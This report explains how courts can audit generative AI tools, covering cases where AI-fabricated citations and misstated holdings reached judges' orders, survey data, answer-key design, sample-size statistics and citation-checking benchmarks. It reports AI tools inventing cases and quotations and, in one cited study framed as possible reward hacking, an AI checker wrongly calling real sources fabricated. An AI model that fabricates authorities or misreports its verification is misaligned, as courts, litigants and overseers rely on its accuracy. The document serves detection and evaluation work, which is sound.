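# Testing AI tools in court: authentic citations, disputed points, planted errors and time for review

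## How AI errors reach court orders, and what a test must measure

Judges and court staff use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to find law, condense long filings and, less often, draft. These tools can invent court decisions or misstate the outcome of real ones, and in the United States several orders issued in a judge's name have contained invented material. A court can find out how far to rely on a tool by running an audit, which tests the tool, alone or together with the people who check its output, against an answer key the court sets beforehand. What the audit needs to measure depends on where errors get in and who has stopped them.

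### What judges and their staff use AI for

The best figures on AI use come from American federal judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 judges, of whom 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%), which covers searching documents and asking questions about them. Each of the other listed tasks, including chronologies and summaries, was below 10%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft orders or other documents for filing in a case.

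These numbers probably understate AI use in chambers, the judge's office of law clerks (junior lawyers), interns and assistants. Judges reported more AI use for research by their staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and some wrote that they did not know what their staff did. Fifteen judges who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had, a few questions earlier, named an AI tool they used, and three of them used it weekly. Because the response rate was only 22.3%, the survey is a better guide to which tasks matter than to exactly how common AI use is. AI errors can reach drafts even though the figure for drafting is low, because research goes straight into drafts.

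In *Judging AI* (2025), a federal judge describes the other tasks in detail, drawing on a trial without a jury over a Texas election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Chambers loaded the record into Merlin, a document search platform with a language model attached, and asked how curbside voting works. Merlin returned a summary within seconds, with links to the transcript. An intern's summary was narrower, drawing on one witness on one day, and the judge thought the intern's version was better for pasting into an opinion.

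The judge then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft findings on one claim, after the court had published its own. Two or three of the 12 pages it produced were relevant, and some of the others concerned parties the court had dismissed from the case. The model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current tools, but it shows how much a judge has to know about a case to spot the problems in such a draft.

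### From filing to signed order

An error can enter at almost any point between the first filing and the signed order, and at most of those points someone can stop it.

| Stage | How an error can enter | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties file briefs, sometimes with a proposed order | A lawyer or litigant cites a case that does not exist | The other side, or a clerk who looks up each citation |
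| A clerk or intern researches the law | A chatbot supplies a fake case or a wrong holding | The same person, by opening the source |
| Staff summarise the filings and the record | One side's allegation turns into a fact | Someone who compares the summary with the record |
| Staff draft the order | Invented quotations or parties appear, and earlier errors carry over | A second clerk, helped by citation-checking software |
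| The judge approves the order and chambers posts it | The wrong version goes out | The judge, or whoever posts it |
| The order is public | Chambers issues a correction with new or leftover errors | The parties, the press, an appeals court |

The Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam* began at the first of these stages. A wife asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, and the court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals, noted that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and that the lawyer's earlier filing had cited the same two cases. The appeals court made no finding on who or what had invented them. Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders, according to Reason (2025). The wife's side discovered that the cases were fake. On 30 June 2025 the appeals court vacated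 (cancelled) the order, directed a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. By its count, 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's appeal brief were fictitious or irrelevant to the point.

On the same day, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Defence lawyers wrote to the court about errors in the opinion on 22 July, and Senator Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, later listed the errors they had found. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that the cited sources do not contain. It also attributed quotations to decisions that lack them, and reported that courts had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the lawyers named three cases whose outcome or holding the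 opinion misstated. Because the parties were real and the cases largely real, a search for nonexistent cases would have found few of these errors. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the letter and issued a new one on 19 August.

Judge Neals (2025) explained the episode in a letter meant for the Senate. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, without permission and against the rules of chambers and the law school. Chambers then posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checking. Neals had previously told staff about the ban on generative AI verbally, and has since put it in writing.

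The third case is the most instructive because the errors remained after the first correction. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal court in southern Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reported that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, among them the Mississippi Library Association. The order also named as defendants two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles, attributed to the statute four phrases it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. The state's lawyers objected two days later, and chambers posted a replacement on 23 July.

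Judge Wingate (2025) gave the Senate much the same account as Neals. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public information from the docket (the court's case file), and chambers posted an early draft that had skipped review. By the judges' accounts, neither court's draft went through the normal review, and neither judge offered evidence of how much that review would have caught.

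The replacement order gives some reason for doubt. Everyone involved knew that the first version was defective when chambers issued the replacement, yet it still cited a nonexistent decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above Wingate's, vacated a later injunction in the case and sent the case to a different judge. The court cited "extraordinarily grave errors" that also included misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

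Wingate did not tell the Senate how chambers had checked the replacement. Under the new routine, a second clerk independently reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from the Westlaw database and attach it. Printing would expose a nonexistent case at once, but it does much less to catch a misreading of a real case unless the second clerk reads the printout.

### How often it happens

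Nobody has a rate for AI errors in court. The usual source for numbers is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. A "hallucination" is false content that an AI tool presents as fact. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to a count by the software vendor Vaquill AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

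Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from some decisions he includes at his discretion, and does not try to track all fake citations in court filings. The total therefore depends on how often someone notices such material and a court writes about it. Because the total has no denominator and covers only what parties file, it is of little help in estimating errors in judges' own drafts.

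### Why a model invents a citation

A language model, the program behind these tools, builds its answer by predicting likely next words from patterns in the text it learned from. It doesn't look anything up unless someone connects it to a search system. In Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), Pablo Arredondo, a specialist at the company, which sells legal research software, points out that the same process produces both good answers and hallucinations. For a famous case, the likely words tend to be true because the case's name and details appear so often in the text the model learned from. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, contrasts *Roe v. Wade* with a random Tennessee case about nuisance, which a general chatbot will probably make up. A judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues described a clerk who, out of curiosity, had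 an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched, and 10 of the 11 cases in the memo were fake.

Citations lend themselves to this because their form is so regular. Take a real one, from the New York decision on lawyers who had filed cases made up by ChatGPT:

*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 448 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

The parties' names come first. The number 678 is the volume, and "F. Supp. 3d" is the third series of the Federal Supplement, the reporter (series of books) that prints the decisions. The decision starts on page 443, and 448 is the pincite, the exact page that is supposed to support the writer's statement. The court (the Southern District of New York) and the year are in brackets.

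The lawyer's appeal brief in *Shahid* cited *Johnson v. Johnson*, 285 Ga. 408 (2009). The Georgia judges searched for it by name, by citation and by its supposed holding, and found nothing. The citation's form is correct, and its volume fits its year, since Watkins cites a genuine 2009 decision at 286 Ga. 16 elsewhere in the ruling. A legal error gave the fake away on reading. The brief described an award of attorney's fees for an appeal, but Georgia courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute in question does not allow such an award.

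With retrieval, the system first searches a chosen set of documents for relevant passages, then gives them to the model along with the question. If the set is a database of genuine decisions, the tool is much less likely to invent one. Jaitley and colleagues note that misreporting what a genuine decision held is harder to eliminate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems with retrieval. Vendors have changed their products since, so a court should not assume that range applies to a tool it is considering today. But better models have not eliminated the problem. Hicks describes recent tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside.

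### Scoring whoever does the checking

The same three numbers measure how well software or a clerk checks citations. Suppose a draft contains 50 citations, 10 of them wrong and 40 correct. A clerk flags 12 as errors, of which 8 are wrong and 4 are correct.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the clerk flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors: 8 out of 12, or 67%.
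- The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the clerk wrongly flags: 4 out of 40, or 10%.

Recall alone is easy to inflate. A clerk who flagged all 50 citations would have 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate, and the flags would not show which citations were wrong.

Precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. If only 20 of 1,000 citations are wrong, a clerk with the same recall and false positive rate as before catches 16 errors and raises 98 false alarms, so precision drops to 14%. A court that tests its staff on drafts with far more errors than usual will see much higher precision than it gets in ordinary work.

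### The four questions

An audit of an AI tool in a court asks:

1. Do the citations lead to real sources, and do those sources support the statements attached to them?
2. Do the summaries keep disputed matters disputed, so that an allegation stays an allegation and unsettled law stays unsettled?
3. Do the people who review drafts find errors that someone has planted there on purpose?
4. When the tool saves drafting time, does any of that time go to checking the draft against its sources?

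A court cannot infer the answer to one of these questions from another. A tool could cite only genuine cases, each to the right page, and still take a side. In the Texas election case, the parties disagreed about which constitutional standard applied, and Merlin's draft used the plaintiffs'. The judge had settled on the same standard but suspected that the tool used it because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs, an influence that a citation check would not detect.

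An accurate tool doesn't guarantee careful reviewers either. Someone who has opened 99 sound citations may accept the hundredth without checking it. Accepting a wrong machine output that one would have judged correctly alone is called over-reliance or automation bias. Reviewers who do well on planted errors in a scheduled test may have only ten minutes for the same job in a busy week, and an hour logged doesn't prove that anyone opened the sources. By the judges' own account, the first New Jersey and Mississippi orders went out without proper review. Only a record of review time would have shown that the reviewers in those chambers, however good they were, had not been asked to check the orders.

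## Choosing the cases and building the answer key

Before anyone runs the tool, a court has to choose the task, the cases and the form of the documents, and decide what the right answers are. Those choices determine which conclusions the audit can support.

### One task per test

A bench memo prepares a judge for a hearing or decision by setting out the issues and the law, and it often recommends a result. A case summary only condenses what is already in the file, so a reviewer can score it against the file alone. To score a memo, the reviewer also has to know which authorities the tool should have found, because reading the memo won't reveal that it left out a controlling case. If an audit combines the two tasks, its average failure rate won't accurately describe either one.

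*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The tool's good record on the first task is weak evidence that it will do the second well. It is safer to define the task narrowly, for example as "a one-page summary of both sides' briefs on a motion to dismiss, from filings of up to 60 pages", and to record the tool's version and settings with it.

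### Closed cases or live ones

Closed cases are easier to test with than open ones. The record is complete, nobody's rights depend on the output, and the people who build the answer key can take their time. But the file may contain the answer, and the case may have been in the model's training data.

The first of these problems can be severe. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on decisions from five national court registries. It also tested a keyword search that used no model and looked for the name of a possible answer near the top of each decision. The search scored 96% on sorting Dutch decisions by type of document, where always guessing the most common type would score 50%. When Ovcharov masked the names of the answers, one model's score on that task fell from 100% to 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5's hardly changed.

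A court can guard against this by rebuilding the file as it stood on the day a clerk would have used the tool, without the order, later docket entries or any header that gives away the result. A keyword search is an easy way to check the rebuilt file for anything that should have been removed. Scoring a few outputs by hand is also worthwhile, because the scoring program can make mistakes. In an earlier release of Ovcharov's benchmark, the program marked correct answers wrong because they contained accents, which understated accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 points.

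The evidence on training exposure is more mixed. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used 5,314 multiple-choice items from American opinions, each asking which of five holdings a court had attributed to a case it cited. Given only the citation, the strongest models picked the right holding in about three of four items, against one in five by chance, so they knew much of the case law. Yet when Demir gave them the passage, anonymising its case names and citations lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. The models therefore seem not to have needed to recognise the case, but the rest of each passage kept its wording. A model that had memorised the passage might still have recognised it, and Demir does not rule this out.

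*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Accuracy on law questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, fell by 19.8 points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly. Some of that drop could be because indirect questions are harder. Exposure probably also matters more when a model answers from memory than when it is given the relevant documents, as it would be for a summary.

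One remedy is to alter the cases. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoners or Translators?* that exposure had partly inflated scores on a public set of tax problems. They made new versions by changing the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, or the figures in the tax rules, and then recalculated the answers. A court could do the same with a closed debt case by moving the date of the last payment so that the claim comes too late. Someone then has to change the date everywhere it appears, or the tool may make an error because of a contradiction that the court introduced.

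Live cases avoid both problems because no ruling exists yet. But the answer key can't be written until someone has worked through the case. Staff who see the tool's output early may also let it influence a real decision, and confidential material may go to a vendor. Cases that closed after the model's training cutoff are a reasonable compromise, provided the tool cannot find the ruling by searching the web.

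### Public benchmarks or the court's own files

A public benchmark comes with an answer key and lets a court compare several tools cheaply. But Williams points out that a benchmark score carries over to a court's work only if the task, the length and the type of document are similar. The benchmark may also be out of date, or the tools may have seen its cases in training. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for drafting Chinese judgments, acknowledges that published judgments may not represent unpublished ones, that the law will move on from a fixed set of cases, and that nobody outside the companies can fully determine what closed models saw in training.

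The court's own files match its work much better than a public benchmark does, but staff have to build the key and protect the contents, and other courts can't easily compare their results. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests leading models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside experts can contribute data. As a compromise, a group of courts could contribute a shared set if they could clear the files for release. A single court can best use a public benchmark to shorten its list of candidates before testing them on its own files.

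Those files should include both scans and clean text, in roughly the proportions in which the court receives them. Before a model can read a scanned page, other software has to turn the image into text, and one misread digit can produce a wrong date or sum. The court needs separate results for each format, because clean text isolates the model's own errors and scans show what staff will actually get. Running a few documents in both forms will show how many of the errors come from the conversion.

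### How a Stanford team built an answer key

The most useful worked example is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). It audited 188 default judgments that the Superior Court of Los Angeles County had granted to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. A plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which decides the case without a contest, when the defendant doesn't respond to the lawsuit. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim.

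The team began with 200 cases from 2023 and 2024, half sampled from requests for default judgment and half from judgments granted. It then removed cases that belonged to another category or lacked three complete annotations. The files averaged about 55 pages, a mix of text and scanned images.

A practising lawyer led the work on the guidelines, under a law professor's supervision. The team wrote them with the court's judges and research attorneys, through several rounds of revision, and based them on California's statute on debt buyers. There were seven requirements, each divided into smaller questions. For the date of last payment, for example, an annotator had to establish:

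- whether the complaint alleges a date
- whether evidence in a sworn declaration supports that date
- whether the plaintiff filed within four years of it

A case failed the requirement if the answer to any of these questions was "no". Splitting a requirement into questions makes disagreements easier to trace, because two annotators who reach different results can see which question they answered differently.

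The lawyer trained law students to apply the guidelines and mark each question "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "unclear". The students took an average of 14.1 minutes per case and chose "unclear" for only 11 of 8,400 answers. The team then measured how often annotators agreed on each requirement.

| Requirement | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debtor's address | 95% | 0.77 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 97% | 0.65 |
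| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 0.61 |
| Last payment and time limit | 88% | 0.60 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 92% | 0.50 |
| Defendant's agreement to the debt | 100% | none |
| Sworn declaration | 100% | none |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters because most cases satisfy most requirements, so two people who ticked "satisfied" without reading would nearly always agree. For the written-off balance, 92% agreement with a kappa of 0.50 implies chance agreement of about 84%, so the annotators achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. They found every case valid on the last two requirements, which makes chance agreement 100% and leaves kappa undefined. By the usual labels for kappa, agreement was "substantial" on three requirements and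 "moderate" on two.

The team thought these figures could be better, so it collected a third independent annotation for every case and took the answer that at least two of the three annotators gave. If each annotator were independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. Real errors are less independent, because an ambiguous guideline can lead all three annotators to the same wrong answer, and a vote won't reveal the mistake. A court should therefore review and rewrite the questions with low kappa before it scores any tool. It should also keep the annotators from seeing the tool's answers.

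Worledge and colleagues decided against using the court's original rulings as the answer key because limits on time and staff may have distorted them. Using them would also have made the court's own error rate zero by definition. The team later built an AI assistant and tried it with law students. They used 20 of the cases to develop the assistant and held back the other 168 for evaluation, so that nobody could tune it to the test.

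Default judgments suit this method unusually well because most of the questions are about what a document contains. For a bench memo on unsettled law, competent lawyers may disagree for good reasons, and a two-to-one vote would make the answer look certain when it isn't. For such questions, the key should accept more than one answer or record the point as unsettled.

### The court's own error rate

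Worledge and colleagues found that 4% of the 188 cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim brought too late. In 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. These reviews used no AI tools. From weekly caseloads and staff hours, the team estimated that the court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

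A court that compares a tool with perfection may reject one that would have improved its work. Of 92 cases sampled at the request stage, the court had refused none on the audited requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. A tool that caught three of those six would have a recall of only 50%, but it would still improve on the staff, who caught none, as long as it didn't also flag many sound cases.

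The comparison has to use the same cases and the same answer key, and it should separate types of error. A tool might catch more late claims than staff do but invent citations, which staff working without AI would rarely do, and a single error total would hide that trade-off. Testing staff who have the written guidelines but no tool would also be useful. Worledge and colleagues note that a checklist may raise accuracy by itself, and their annotators had more than three times as long per case as court staff.

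The audit is a limited baseline. It contains only judgments the court granted, so it cannot show how often the court wrongly refuses one. The sample is also fairly small for measuring rare defects, because 4% of 188 is seven or eight cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 8%. With up to 30,000 requests a year, that could mean between 600 and 2,400 wrongful judgments.

### How large a sample

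The same uncertainty applies to the tool, even when it makes no errors at all. Suppose a court checks 300 citations and every one is sound. The usual formula for a confidence interval then gives a range from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper bound for a test with no failures, which they derived for small medical trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

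upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 citations this gives 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by n. A court can also use the formula to decide how many citations to test. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, it needs 59 citations without a failure. A limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.1% requires nearly 3,000.

All this assumes that the citations are independent, but citations in the same document usually are not. They come from the same question and often the same search, so if one is bad, others are more likely to be bad too. The standard correction is the design effect, where m is the number of citations per document and ρ (rho) is the correlation between citations in the same document:

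design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 10 citations per document and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing 300 by 1.9 gives an effective sample of about 158, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.9%.

| How the court collects 300 citations | Correlation | Effective sample | Upper bound with no failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 from each of 300 documents | any | 300 | 1.0% |
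| 3 from each of 100 documents | 0.1 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 10 from each of 30 documents | 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 10 from each of 30 documents | 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 10 from each of 30 documents | 1.0 | 30 | 9.5% |

It is better to check a few citations from each of many documents. A court that checks 10 per document would need about 57 documents, rather than 30, to restore a 1% bound at a correlation of 0.1.

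The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, with a very wide range, but those figures come from education and are only a guide here. A test with no failures has no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so the court should report the bound for several values of it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also warns that putting an effective sample size into the exact formula gives only an approximate result, and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly. For tests with some failures, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that accounts for clusters, though it may be unreliable in small tests. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of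 the right width across sample sizes.

A larger sample won't fix a badly chosen one. Kaur shows that a clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the population the tester sampled. A clean result on 300 sound citations from typed commercial briefs therefore sets no bound for handwritten prison petitions. Repeated runs don't count as new cases either, because five summaries of one file all belong to a single cluster.

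### Williams's objection to sampling

Williams, who works at a New York state appeals court, raises a more basic objection, that "statistical methods do not apply" to generated documents. He contrasts them with technology-assisted review, in which software picks out the relevant documents from a large collection in a lawsuit. That collection is fixed, lawyers can check a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. He argues that a generated document is a particular piece of writing, not a sample from anything. Checking it can take as much work as writing it again, and one fabricated citation in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of relevant documents.

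The claim is wrong if taken literally, because each of the 188 Los Angeles cases was also unique and the team could still estimate how often the court had erred. To test a tool, the court can draw files at random, run the tool on each and score the outputs against a key. The share that fail estimates the failure rate among all the outputs that one version of the tool would produce on that court's files for one task.

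NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The second has wider confidence intervals because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Williams himself wants evaluations to report failure rates by task, which assumes that those rates can be estimated.

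The objection is partly right, because a failure rate doesn't show whether a particular output is correct. If 1% of citations fail, independently of each other, an order with 20 citations still has about an 18% chance of containing at least one bad one, and the rate doesn't identify which. Courts face the same problem with expert evidence, where "scientists generalize while courts particularize", as Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) write in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*. Research on when women should start having mammograms informs a patient's decision without settling it. Similarly, a measured failure rate can help a court decide how much checking a type of output needs, but someone still has to check the sources for each order.

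Williams is also right about the work involved. A clerk can look up a citation in minutes, but building a key for a bench memo may require researching the whole question from scratch. If a court can test only 30 memos and finds no serious error in any of them, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of such errors is below 9.5%. The court also needs a new sample to test each new version of the tool.

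## Checking that citations lead to authentic sources

A clerk can check that a cited case exists by looking up the reference, but no free database holds every American decision. A checker that treats every missing case as fake will therefore flag many genuine ones. The procedure has to distinguish citations the checker has disproved from those it couldn't find.

### The five steps

For each document that the AI tool produces, the auditor should:

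1. List every citation, with its case name, reference, court, year and any quoted words.
2. Look up the reference in a database of decisions.
3. Compare the name, court and year with those of the decision at that reference.
4. Search the text of the decision for the quoted words.
5. Send whatever is still unresolved to a person.

Software can do most of the listing. Eyecite, an open-source program that the nonprofit Free Law Project built with a Harvard library lab, picks out case citations from running text, but the list can still have gaps. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study, mentions a Nevada litigant who cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. Because the citation has no volume or page number, a lookup that needs both will miss it. Short forms such as "id.", which refers to the previous source, also need matching to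 the full citation. Someone should therefore read the document once against the list.

The lookup has to query a database, because a chatbot may only guess again when asked whether a case exists. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested 21 models without access to a database. When asked to supply authorities, 20 of the 21 gave specific but misleading answers more than 94% of the time.

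The check must also compare case names, because a wrong citation can still match a real decision in the database. A model generated the citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" for Liu and colleagues, but the decision that starts on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The comparison has to allow for abbreviations, since lawyers write "FOP Lodge No. 89" for "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89", and a program that required identical names would wrongly flag such citations.

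Checking the court and year helps when a fake citation resembles a real case. The *Mata* filings cited an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and attributed it to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. UNC Law Library notes that *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* is a real but unrelated 2008 decision from a trial court in New York. A clerk who searched for "Varghese v. China" and stopped at the first result could easily mistake the real case for the one cited.

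Software can search for a quotation's exact words, but a person should check the ones that almost match, because lawyers legitimately shorten quotations and mark their changes with brackets and ellipses. Liu and colleagues found some differences too trivial to score either way, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking".

### Confirmed, contradicted or unresolved

The auditor should record one of three outcomes for each citation:

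- Confirmed: the decision at that reference matches the name, court and year, and contains any quoted words.
- Contradicted: the source shows that something is wrong, for example because another case occupies that page.
- Unresolved: the checker has found neither a match nor a conflict.

"Not found" belongs in the third group. The most widely available free lookup is CourtListener, a database of American court opinions that Free Law Project runs. According to Free Law Project's documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the version that other software can query covers 18,119,492 citations and returns one of five codes for each citation it receives.

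| Code | Result | What the auditor should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | One match | Compare name, court and year |
| 300 | Several matches | Use the name to find the right one, if any |
| 404 | Valid form, no match | Mark as unresolved |
| 400 | Unknown series of reports, as in "33 Umbrella 422" | Mark as unresolved and check the abbreviation |
| 429 | No lookup, because the request went over a limit | Send the citation again |

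Only the first two codes indicate a match, but the other codes don't prove that a citation is fabricated. The service looks up at most 250 citations per request, so a program that treated every code except 200 as proof of a fake would flag every citation after the 250th.

A lookup for a genuine case can return a 404 for several reasons. CourtListener may not have the decision, or may have it without the number assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial services. The citation may also give a page inside the decision instead of its first page. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5 looked up "130 S. Ct. 608" and found nothing because the decision, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, starts on page 599.

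To show that a case doesn't exist, someone has to search a source that should contain it. For a published decision, that means checking the cited page of the volume, in print or on a commercial service. For an unpublished decision, the best source is the court's own docket.

Automated checkers are prone to skip the work of confirming that a source is authentic. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used an AI judge with live web search to decide whether citations were genuine. When its searches started working poorly, the judge failed to confirm real works and tended to call them fabricated. An auditor can see this happening if the checker has an "unresolved" option and logs failed searches.

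Contradicted citations also need a person to check them, because some are ordinary slips. In a brief filed in *Abbey v. United States* before the AI era, the lawyers cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. The auditor should correct this citation and count it separately as a slip, because a real *Vela* exists from the right court and year and its reference differs by one digit. Read literally, the citation would count as fabricated, because the name and the reference belong to different sources.

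A database search can also make a fake case look real. The judge in *Mata* attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to the ruling as an exhibit. UNC Law Library says Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded the opinion's full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. The companies removed the text within days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same reference. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspect citations, and Westlaw on 797.

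A mention in another document doesn't prove that a case exists. GPT-5 verified one obscure decision, *Walters v. Benedict College*, from a court document that cited it. That case was real, but the same method would also have confirmed *Varghese*, a fabricated case named in a genuine federal opinion.

An audit should report how many citations were confirmed, contradicted and unresolved. If those counts are 270, 3 and 27 out of 300, the failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10% until someone resolves the remaining 27.

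### What the databases and tools lack

CourtListener's lookup failed to find 2,854 (10.2%) of the 27,949 distinct case citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, which is the best figure on its gaps. Most of the missing citations had Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The briefs date from 2012 to 2021, so AI is very unlikely to have invented the cases.

CourtListener's lookup also does not check statutes, law journals or short forms. Some of its opinions lack the page numbers of the printed reports, which makes page references hard to check. CourtListener has no finished citator, a service that shows whether later courts have overturned a decision, though Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building one. The public web page checks only one citation at a time, so a court that wants to check whole documents needs someone to write a short program. The service accepts 60 citations a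 minute, so an audit of 300 takes five minutes. In May 2026 Free Law Project (2026) lowered its general default limit from 5,000 requests an hour to protect its systems, and it offers higher limits to paying members.

Westlaw and Lexis fill most of these gaps by providing page numbers, unpublished decisions and citators. Liu and colleagues cite charges of up to $100 per query for these services. PACER, the federal courts' filing system, charges by the page. Most courts already have a commercial subscription, so connecting an automated checker to the service is a bigger obstacle for them than the price.

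Citations are easier to check in Canada. CanLII, a free database run by a nonprofit, has generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". However, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, so people have to do the searching.

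Several tools now combine the steps. Mellea-LRC, an open-source checker described in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), extracts case citations, verifies them and checks whether they support the document. Its developers tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, and it takes about eight minutes per document. The framework behind it can work with small models that run on a laptop, which would suit a court that doesn't want to send drafts to a vendor. The announcement gives no recall or precision figures, and because the test filings all contained false citations, the trial is a poor guide to how often the tool would raise false alarms on sound filings.

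Counsel Stack says its commercial *Citation Verification API* checks cases, statutes, regulations and quotations against more than 29 million citations in about 45 seconds. A court should test any such product on documents with a known answer key before relying on it.

### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, the most detailed public test of citation checkers so far. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts before 2022 and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They added 300 short statements by older language models, each describing the holding of a real case. They checked these statements against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right. The 1,300 items contain 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of these have one of five types of error.

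| Error | How the team planted it | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent citation | Swapped the reference for a random volume and page in an invented series of reports | 158 |
| Mismatched case name | Replaced the name or the reference with that of another real case | 189 |
| Wrong page reference | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same decision | 177 |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | 167 |
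| Misstated content | Had a model alter the holding, and added the wrong statements from the 300 | 416 |

The team planted the first two types consistently throughout a brief so that a checker couldn't spot a fake by comparing it with a correct citation of the same case elsewhere. A second legal expert reviewed 40 of the misstated holdings and agreed with the labels for 95% of them.

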